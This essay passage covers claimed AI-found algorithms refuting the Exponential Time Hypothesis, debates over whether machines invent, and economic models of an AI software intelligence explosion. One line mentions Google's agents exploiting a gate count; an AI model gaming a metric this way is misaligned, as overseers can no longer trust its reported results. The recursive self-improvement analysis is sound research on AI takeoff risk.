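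Researchers use ETH to show that other problems are hard. Take the problem of coloring the nodes of a network with three colors so that linked nodes always differ. One can translate any 3-SAT formula into such a network, which has a valid coloring exactly when the formula has a solution. The number of nodes is proportional to the number of variables and clauses together. A subexponential coloring algorithm would therefore yield one for 3-SAT, so if ETH is true, no such coloring algorithm exists. (A known technique called sparsification deals with formulas that have far more clauses than variables.)

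Hundreds of papers rely on arguments of this kind. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). An algorithm can find k nodes that are all linked to each other in a network of n nodes by trying every group of k, which takes about nᵏ steps. ETH implies that no algorithm can do essentially better.

### OpenAI's bound

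OpenAI announced its claim on 26 October 2026. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that an internal model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. The claimed algorithm makes no random choices and needs only a polynomial amount of memory. For any fixed k, it counts the solutions of a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses in this time, as Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, report:

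```
(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))
```

The first factor is only polynomial. In the second, the exponent is n divided by √(log n)/log log n, and this divisor grows without limit but extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent would be 0.71n for a million variables, 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.16n for 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even then, the algorithm would beat the 1.307ⁿ record only above about 10⁷⁹ variables. For formulas whose number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, OpenAI claims a slightly better bound without the log log n factor.

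### Pulling a formula apart

Suppose a formula has 100 variables in two groups of 50, and no clause contains variables from both. You could count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts, checking 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. But in hard formulas, clauses link every group to the others. OpenAI's main algorithm gradually changes what the clauses refer to until the formula splits, then works back to the count for the original formula.

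Dias and Lima illustrate this with two short clauses, (a or b) and (b or c), which share the variable b. Give each clause a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. Multiplying the two scores and adding up the products over all eight assignments gives the number of solutions. Now replace b in the second clause only with the mixture (1 − T)·b + T·c, where T is an adjustable number:

| b | c | Values of a that satisfy the first clause | Score of the second clause | Contribution to the sum |
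|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 − T | 2 − 2T |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 5 − 2T. At T = 0 the formula is the original one, and the sum is 5, the correct count. At T = 1 the second clause no longer contains b, so the formula splits into one part with a and b and another with c. The first part has three good assignments and the second has one, so the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. Since the sum is linear in T, its value 3 and slope −2 at T = 1 are enough to recover the value 5 at T = 0.

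For a large formula, the sum is a polynomial of high degree, so reconstructing it takes many values or slopes. Adding more values of T at which the formula splits doesn't solve this by itself. The weight 1 − T is zero only at T = 1, and removing b at two values of T requires a quadratic weight, which can raise the degree of the whole sum. The algorithm therefore computes slopes, slopes of slopes and so on, up to some order q. It also leaves some links in place, but only through summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group. For every possible combination of summary values, it counts the groups separately.

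The work for one value of T is roughly the product of three factors:

- 2^(2n/r) for counting within a group, if there are r groups of up to 2n/r variables.
- The number of possible combinations of summary values.
- The number of ways to choose up to q of the n variables, times at most 2^q, for the slopes.

Smaller groups require more summaries or slopes. In OpenAI's construction, r is about √(log n)/(log log n)², so the exponent of the first factor is about n·(log log n)²/√(log n). There are about n/(r·log n) summaries, each with at most a small power of n possible values, so listing their combinations takes 2 to a power of about n/r, the same as for the groups. The order q is about n·log log n/√(log n), and choosing q of the n variables adds another factor of log log n to the exponent. All three exponents therefore grow at the same rate, which is slower than n.

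This gives a bound with (log log n)² in the exponent. An appendix to OpenAI's manuscript obtains the better bound, with a single log log n, by using a tensor network, which combines small tables of numbers. Dias and Lima also found a limit on how fast the simplest version of the main algorithm, which scores each clause directly, can run. On typical random formulas with more than three clauses per variable, this version takes time at least 2 to a power proportional to √n. The limit does not apply to OpenAI's other versions.

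### Anthropic's algorithm

Anthropic's paper is dated 26 October, the same day as OpenAI's announcement. It claims the same growth rate for 3-SAT, both for solving it and for counting solutions, and comes with its own Lean proof. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm works. The algorithm turns the formula into K tables of numbers, and every pair of tables shares a string of bits. Each setting of all the bits picks out one entry from each table. The answer is the product of these entries, summed over all settings. With three tables, this means multiplying three matrices and adding up the diagonal of the result.

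The algorithm rewrites the requirement that two tables agree on their shared bits as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. It then merges groups of tables in each term and repeats the process. Each further level squares the number of tables, K, and divides the exponent per shared bit by √2. Three further levels raise K from 4 to 65,536 but lower the exponent only to 35% of its starting value. Since squaring K doubles log K, the exponent is proportional to 1/√(log K), which explains the square root in the final bound.

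It is unclear how independent Anthropic's result was of OpenAI's. Fortnow writes that Anthropic released its paper after OpenAI's. Anthropic's recursion is quite different from OpenAI's main algorithm, which makes copying unlikely, although OpenAI's appendix also uses tensor networks. But just knowing that ETH was false would have helped Anthropic, because it would have meant that a search for such an algorithm could succeed.

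### Formulas too long to write down

Neither company presents its algorithm as practical to run. OpenAI's manuscript doesn't state its constants, so Dias and Lima tried several possible values and calculated how many variables a formula would need before the general bound beat brute force. A constant of 2 would require about 10³² variables, a constant of 3 about 10¹²⁶, and a constant of 10 about 10³⁵¹⁷. They then traced the constants through the appendix. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an advantage over brute force only if the total number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

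Majdoddin estimated when the algorithms would overtake the best earlier ones:

| Algorithm | Type of formula | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tensor networks | As many clauses as variables | 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses |
| Anthropic | As many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's improvements | As many clauses as variables | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
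| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's improvements | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

2^33,858 is about 10^10,192. Majdoddin wrote the paper with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, but he notes that Tulsyan got the same figure in a separate calculation that used brute force as the comparison. Better constants can't bring the crossover for general formulas down to a practical size. The exponent per shared bit has to fall to around 1/10,000 before the algorithm is faster, and because that exponent shrinks like 1/√(log K), log K must grow by a factor of roughly 100 million. Majdoddin argues that no algorithm of the same general design can be faster than the earlier ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

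### What would follow if ETH is false

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P equals NP. The claimed running time is far from polynomial, since doubling n roughly squares the bound, whereas it multiplies a polynomial such as n³ by only 8.

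Most other problems in NP don't become subexponential either, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. A natural way to express connectedness is for each of the n nodes to point to a neighbor in a tree. Each pointer takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n·log n variables. For that many variables, OpenAI's bound has an exponent of about n·√(log n)·log log n, which is larger than the exponent of n for trying all 2ⁿ subsets of nodes. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, for which the best known algorithm still takes about 2ⁿ steps.

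Results based on ETH would lose their proofs, but they could still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them hold in a slightly weaker form under an older conjecture. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990 that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems in 2 to the power L^(1−ε) steps, where L is the length of the formula and ε is any fixed number above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because dividing n by roughly √(log n) saves less than any fixed power of n. For three-coloring a network of n nodes, ETH rules out every subexponential algorithm, while the older conjecture rules out only those that take at most 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps. It doesn't rule out smaller savings, such as a factor of log n in the exponent.

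### What Lean leaves to people

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker theorem than the one in the manuscript. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the exponent in the formal theorem contains (log log n)², as in the main algorithm. That bound is enough to disprove ETH. The proof also covers exact counting and the polynomial limit on memory, but OpenAI doesn't claim in its notes that the proof verifies the sharper bound.

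Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed for any proof "verified in Lean": whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but people have to judge whether the statement is right.

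A small change can make a statement about algorithms worthless. Compare these two:

- There is an algorithm that, for every formula, returns the correct count within the time limit.
- For every formula, there is an algorithm that returns the correct count within the time limit.

The version that begins with "for every formula" is easy to prove. Each formula has some number of solutions, and a program that just prints that number is fast. Lean would accept this proof, even though it doesn't show how fast 3-SAT can be solved. A definition of running time that counted an enormous calculation as one step would be just as misleading, much like the gate count that Google's agents exploited.

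Some theorems are easier to check in this respect. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The statement he proved is one line long and was already in Lean's mathematical library, so he didn't write it himself. For ETH, reviewers also have to check how the formal proof defines a formula, its encoding, the machine and its running time.

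### The review

Impagliazzo and Paturi of the University of California San Diego are leading an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Williams had long doubted ETH, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Enter.co reports that the three asked OpenAI for all its raw data and said their participation should not count as a certification. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and to fund a conference. UA.News reports in *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* that a mathematical advisory panel OpenAI had set up recommended that AI companies not give chosen individuals priority access to results. The panel's reasons were that this can bias the selection of reviewers and lend those individuals' reputation to a claim.

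Within two days of the announcement, two other specialists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a simpler proof without waiting for the review. Kintali's gives a separate algorithm for each c above zero, with a running time of about 2^(cn). *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that such algorithms don't automatically combine into a single subexponential one, but they are enough to disprove ETH as Impagliazzo and Paturi stated it. Kintali presents his proof as a simplified exposition of OpenAI's, so it isn't an independent discovery, but he would probably have found any serious error in the main argument while rewriting it. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof himself but considered it "safe to assume" that ETH is false.

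Two different algorithms, each with a Lean proof, and two human rewrites are strong evidence for claims this new, but the refutation remains a claim until reviewers confirm it. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the experts' judgement as pending, and in early December Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer* still called both companies' results claims.

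## Is this genuine invention?

Reviewers can establish whether a proof is correct, but they can't settle whether the machine that produced it invented anything. That depends partly on how much people supplied and partly on what the word "invention" means. Two cases from earlier sections help to test the arguments. One is FunSearch's bin-packing rule. The other is the polynomial packing behind the 9/4 bound, in which OpenAI's model got three products out of one longer one and which Pass later generalised. The four questions from the first section give different answers for the two:

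| Question | Bin-packing rule | Polynomial packing |
|---|---|---|
| How can one check it? | By packing test lists; no proof covers other lists | By reading a proof; several teams have written their own |
| Was it in the literature? | No earlier version is known | No earlier version is known, though parts of the surrounding proof follow published work |
| How general is it? | It does well on lists like those used in the search | It works for polynomials of every length |
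| Who supplied what? | People: the problem, the packing program and the evaluator. Model: the scoring function | People: the problem and the earlier theory. Model: the packing and the first proof |

### What we know how to order

The oldest objection comes from the notes Ada Lovelace added to her 1843 translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her notes include a table of operations for calculating Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas. Her description fits that example exactly, since the table lists every step in advance.

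In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing considered the objection that machines never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't simply grow from what they were taught. He also considered the objection that machines never surprise us, and wrote that they often surprised him. He thought this objection falsely assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

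FunSearch's designers knew how to set up a search, but they didn't know what rule it would find. The philosophers Duede and Friedman describe the rule in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. It gives every bin with enough room a score, then changes the score of the bin that the standard best-fit rule would choose. It multiplies that score by the size of the item and subtracts the fourth power of the space that would be left over. A gap of 2 lowers the score by 16 and a gap of 10 lowers it by 10,000, so the rule tends to choose that bin only if the fit is very tight.

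Nobody at DeepMind had to think of the fourth power, so FunSearch is a counterexample to Lovelace's sentence if it means that people must know a method before a machine can use it. If it means only that a machine follows its program, it is still true, but a machine can do that and find a method its programmers didn't know. The packing result probably supports Turing too, though OpenAI hasn't made clear whether its staff suggested directions between one preprint and the next.

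### Searching a space that people built

Georgios Mappouras, a computer engineer, made a more careful objection in *Horizontal Innovation Requires More Than Novel Outputs*, published in June 2026 by Mind Matters, a site that openly promotes human exceptionalism. He distinguishes output novelty, where an existing algorithm produces a result people hadn't seen before, from algorithmic novelty, which is a new method. A chess engine plays moves that astonish grandmasters, but people had the idea of combining tree search with pruning. An evolutionary program may choose odd resistor values for a circuit, but people devised the loop of mutation and selection. Mappouras argues that language models also search a space people designed, and that none has created a new computational framework.

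But chess moves and resistor values aren't algorithms. In *The new AI for science is different*, DeWitt separates systems that output an answer, such as a weather map for six hours from now, from systems that output a method for getting answers. He compares the first kind to a forecaster who guesses by intuition. The second kind can produce rules that people can read and debug, like AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for data centres. FunSearch's bin-packing rule is also a method, so here the novel output is a novel algorithm.

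Whether a method is new doesn't depend on who built the system that found it. Mappouras could answer that people designed the search, but that reasoning would also disqualify human inventors. Evolution produced the human brain and teachers trained it, but nobody credits either with the fast Fourier transform, one of Mappouras's own examples of real innovation.

His point about the space is stronger for the bin-packing rule than for the packing, because FunSearch's model could vary only the scoring function, whereas a model that writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language has no such limits. Mappouras also accepts "horizontal" innovation, in which somebody recognises that existing techniques work well together. The untwisting lemma in the 9/4 proof fits this description because it combines known tools in a new way. By his own definition, then, the October result counts against his claim,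 although he wrote before it appeared.

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden divides creativity more finely, into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes a rule of that space, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Boden's example of this third kind is August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists had thought in terms of open chains.

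In Boden's terms, the bin-packing rule is exploratory. The 9/4 proof is at least combinational. It is arguably transformational, since it reached an exponent that the older family of methods provably couldn't, but the lemma is close to the laser method it improves on. The categories overlap here because a new combination can remove an old limit.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new ideas in 38 of the 372 problem families in OpenAI's October release. Xie classifies the central device of the 9/4 argument as "new as a proof of an ω bound", but reports that part of the argument follows a template published by Alman and Li in 2026, which the manuscript doesn't cite. Results across the release often applied an established method in a new setting. One proof about an infinite group, for instance, relies on a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points. Xie found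 no new theory on the scale of those that reorganised whole branches of mathematics in the twentieth century.

These ratings are provisional because AI systems did the initial readings and literature comparisons, the sample favours famous problems, and the later review didn't repeat every search. But the ratings agree with what specialists have written about ω, and they suggest that the objection about founding a field still holds.

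The fifth case in the first section's grading was a technique that others reuse, and the evidence suggests that machines have produced some. Pass turned the three-for-one step into a general framework and worked out how efficient a packing would have to be to bring the exponent down to 2. If OpenAI's November preprint is right, no such packing exists. Xie took a lemma about circuits with three layers of logic gates from another manuscript in the release, and claims to have used it to prove a lower bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers. In both examples a person saw the wider use. The bin-packing rule has not led to any comparable reuse.

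### Who chose the problem

People chose both problems, but human inventors often work on problems that somebody else chose. Karatsuba heard Kolmogorov present his conjecture about multiplication at a Moscow seminar in 1960 and found the faster method within about a week. He was given the problem, the notation and the way of counting steps, but he is still the inventor. Denying a machine credit only because somebody gave it the problem would be inconsistent.

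Choosing a problem can itself be a contribution, though, and so can believing it has a solution. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that most specialists had believed. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that this belief had probably held people back. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in the same article that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

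After reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had solved a 50-year-old problem in under an hour, Thomas Bloom said he expected AI to settle conjectures whose solutions need only existing theory "plus a lot of patience and belief", according to The Decoder. He suspected that few open problems are of this kind, and pointed out that companies report only their successes. The model's persistence was partly due to people, who wrote a prompt that pushed it to keep going. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty can keep people away from problems that turn out to be easy.

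The October release started from about 4,000 problems and its manuscripts cover 372 families, so most of the attempts apparently yielded nothing that OpenAI wanted to publish. The success rate on any one problem therefore seems low, but a company that can afford thousands of attempts doesn't need to know in advance which problems its system can solve.

The 3-SAT result may be another case in which existing theory had brought a solution within reach. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic dates its model's disproof of ETH to 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's and ten days before OpenAI's announcement. If the date is right, Anthropic's model could not have learned from that announcement that ETH was false.

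None of these results shows a machine posing a question that then became a focus of research. Lenat's program AM chose its own topics in the 1970s, but it used his rules about what was interesting and rediscovered known mathematics.

### Does an inventor have to understand?

Some philosophers think discovery requires a certain kind of mind. Duede and Friedman discuss three such requirements, two of them from a 2025 paper by Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini. The finding must express the discoverer's competence in the field, the discoverer must have some insight into that competence, and the discovery must draw on general knowledge of the domain. These requirements explain why the farmers who struck pieces of the Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 don't count as its discoverers. The palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals, do count,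 because they had worked out where to look.

Duede and Friedman reject all three requirements. Their main counterexample is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered the first pulsar as a second-year doctoral student in 1967. She noticed a bit of "scruff" in a radio telescope's recordings, couldn't explain it and kept collecting data. They argue instead that a discovery either reveals a gap in knowledge, as hers did, or bridges a known one, as *Tiktaalik* did. The farmers did neither, because they uncovered the fragments by accident. Specialists knew that better bin-packing rules should exist but didn't know what they were, so Duede and Friedman credit FunSearch with bridging a gap.

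The pulsar is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Bell Burnell had helped build the telescope and knew its ordinary interference well enough to see that this signal was different, which is a form of competence. Their account also needs a way to exclude pocket calculators, which produce results nobody knew before. They say a calculator only speeds up what people could in principle work out by hand, but the same is true of a program that scores a million candidate rules. Genfft, which found previously unknown savings by applying simple rules to long calculations, falls between a calculator and such a program, and their account doesn't clearly classify it.

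The size of the gap a result closes also matters. Most bin-packing rules of this kind did poorly on unfamiliar lists, so FunSearch may have found a rule for one kind of list rather than a better rule for the problem. The 9/4 bound closes a much larger gap, and its proof explains why it is true, whoever or whatever wrote it, whereas the bin-packing program contains no argument for why the fourth power works. The proof answers the complaint that machines deliver results without reasons. It doesn't show that the model understands those reasons, so people who consider understanding essential to invention can still object.

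Duede and Friedman also concede that if a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community, for example by taking part in its exchange of reasons, most current systems don't qualify. They regard this lack of standing as a historical accident that may not last, and they don't propose giving Nobel prizes to machines.

### Who explains the result

Impagliazzo, one of the two researchers who proposed ETH, told AFP that he would have much preferred a human discoverer "who could explain their thought process" (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). People who solve a problem also share the thinking that led to the solution, which he considers often more valuable than the solution itself. He thinks the closest substitute would be access to the model. He expects that AI will soon do most of the solving while people verify and explain the results, but only until AI improves again the following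 year.

His fellow reviewers were more hopeful. Paturi thinks that people will still direct research, and he advises students to learn the tools while developing their own judgement. Williams, who had doubted ETH, felt vindicated and thinks the field is well worth entering. But both worry about company-owned models. Paturi points out that publishing a proof doesn't give others equal access to the system that found it.

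Explanation is useful as well as satisfying. Duede and Friedman argue that when scientists have to explain why a finding is important, others can decide whether it deserves their time. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts. Geekweek reports that three scientists spent ten days making the 3-SAT proof readable before publication.

For some of the October results, OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning. Xie found that these sometimes name sources that the papers omit. In one case, on the motion of charged particles, the summary cites a closely related work six times, but the paper never mentions it. Such summaries provide part of what Impagliazzo finds missing, but they are abridged. Duede and Friedman also warn that nobody can tell whether the reasons a language model gives are the ones that produced its answer.

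The mathematician Terence Tao has predicted large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work, according to an article quoted by Willison (2026). The work on 9/4 partly reversed these roles. The model supplied the constructions, and people simplified, extended and explained them. AI helped with that work too, as Pass used OpenAI's Codex to study the original proof, explore possible constructions and write most of his text, though he states that the main ideas behind his constructions are his own.

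### Whose name goes on the paper

The preprints on ω list OpenAI as their author, and Li cites them that way. In an August 2026 statement about earlier results, quoted by GMX, OpenAI argued that naming a human author for a proof that came wholly from an AI system would misrepresent both what the system did and what human intellectual work is. Staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and they took responsibility for the correctness of the results.

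*Quick clarification on authorship* objects that OpenAI's proposal contradicts both the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics and the rules of the ACM, the largest society of computer scientists. The ACM's rules matter because OpenAI also claims results in theoretical computer science, such as the new lower bounds on arithmetic circuits in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, suggests that mathematicians can treat a result differently if somebody obtained it just by telling an agent to solve the problem.

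Judging whether a result is a genuine invention requires knowing what went into the system. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Checking such a proof in Lean can confirm that it is correct but can't show where its ideas came from.

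## Why do takeoff arguments depend on machines that invent algorithms?

Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether machines can find better algorithms, because AI systems run on algorithms. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI "takeoff", and they disagree about whether it would take months or decades. The case for a fast takeoff usually relies on a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI and the better AI then improves them further.

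### From Good to Yudkowsky

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, examined how such a machine's successors might improve in turn. Together, the argument runs like this:

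1. People build a machine that is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can. (This step requires invention.)
4. Each new machine improves on its own design by enough to keep the process going.
5. Machine intelligence therefore rises far above human intelligence.

A machine that only writes code faster doesn't get past step 2, because people still have to tell it what to build.

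Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Yudkowsky treated step 4 as an open question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability a machine gains when it uses its abilities to get more computing power, faster computers or better cognitive algorithms. He proposed writing down return curves so that historical evidence could contradict them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also reject Good's certainty. In their models, even fully automated AI research need not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if something other than research labour limits progress.

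Another feedback loop needs no new algorithms. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train still more capable AI. But factories and data centres take years to build, while a company can start using better software almost at once. A takeoff within months would therefore have to come mainly from software.

### Why faster coding isn't enough

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Coding takes 60 of them, and the other 40 go to deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and making sense of the results. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the 60 days shrink to 6 and the project takes 46:

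```
speed-up = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 1 / 0.46 ≈ 2.2
```

Suppose coding takes 60 days of a 100-day project. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 40 days, so it could be at most 2.5 times faster. Finishing in 10 days would also require cutting the other work to a quarter, and part of that work is coming up with ideas. The 60% is only an illustration, but any fixed share of work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go.

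A similar limit applies to the algorithms themselves. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computation. If AI cuts one of them to a tenth of the computation it used before, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and even eliminating that process would only halve the total. Some processes also have a ceiling. A routine that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect these limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI improves the easy parts and then stalls until somebody improves the rest.

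### The feedback model

Economists use a simple formula for technological progress that also works for software:

```
growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)
```

A is the level of the software. If a new training method gets the same result with half the computation, A doubles. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes A grow twice as fast. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. At 0.5, doubling their number makes A grow only 41% faster.

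The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas are to find as the software gets better. If β is 1, every doubling of the software's quality, A, halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve, so a company would need ever more researchers to keep growth steady.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If a software advance halves the computation each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. R then rises in step with A, and the formula becomes

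```
growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − β)
```

As A rises, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, slows if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. Researchers often write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

The difference between λ and β has a large effect. The table assumes that A takes 4.5 months to double the first time:

| λ − β | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
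|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 | 14 |
| 0 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 22.5 |
| −0.39 | 4.5, 5.9, 7.7, 10.1, 13.3 | 42 |

All this assumes that AI also invents the new algorithms. If a fixed number of people still had to invent them, instant coding would multiply R by 2.5 once, as in the earlier example, and R would then stop rising. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, growth would jump to 3.6 times its old rate, but it would return to the old rate by the time A had risen about 3.6-fold, or less than two doublings.

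### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

A common objection to an intelligence explosion is that agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. The feedback model already includes this effect in the exponent β, so the dispute is about whether automated research effort would grow fast enough to make up for it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think it might. They rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three areas of AI research from historical data. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the exponents gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the values used above. If these held and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half of full automation.

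But the estimates are very uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so for the first two the data are compatible with slowing progress. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting paper authors, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields and can bias the estimate in either direction.

Another weakness is that the estimates measure reductions in the computation needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computation needed to use one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether research yields equal gains in both. Economists have mostly tested such formulas on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so those tests provide little evidence about growth this fast. r must also eventually fall below 1, because there are physical limits to how efficient software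 can become.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, extended the analysis to two things that r doesn't measure: how large the initial jump from automation would be, and how far software is from its limits. Both papers draw heavily on the same estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, and Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. The three papers therefore support each other much less than three separate studies would.

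Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough with research only partly automated. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

```
return to research effort
  × gain in research effort per point of AI capability
  × gain in capability from better algorithms
```

They set the first to 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

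For a rough comparison, they take a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, and spread that gain over a 16-point rise in the index. That comes to 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high. If it applied only to coding, and coding took 60% of research time, the overall gain would be 1.8-fold, or less than 4% per point. Both per-point figures are averages over more than a year, so the newest models may be adding more per point than earlier models.

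### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training runs of its products used only 10%. Automating this work would add researchers without adding chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A human researcher's daily work corresponds to roughly 500,000 tokens, so this would be enough for 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, but each would have very few chips for experiments.

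Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that this objection holds only if computing power and research labour are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Imagine a company with 100,000 chips where testing an idea takes 1,000 chips for a week. It can test 100 ideas a week, whether a hundred researchers propose them or a hundred million. If one idea in fifty works, the company gets two successes a week.

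Better researchers could choose more promising ideas. If one in ten worked, the company would have ten successes a week with the same chips. But even perfect judgement would bring only 100 successes a week, a fiftyfold gain. To do better, the researchers would have to learn as much from smaller tests. If each test used only 100 chips, the company could try 1,000 ideas a week.

The debate therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for an experiment also lets a company train a final model that would previously have needed twice the computation, and the experiments would have to grow to match. However, researchers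 can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from company data how well labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

Experiments take time as well as chips. The largest training runs can last three months or more. With λ − β = 0.39, the third doubling in the table takes 2.6 months, less than one such run. Companies could improve a finished model instead of training a new one, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much time this would save.

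### A few large changes

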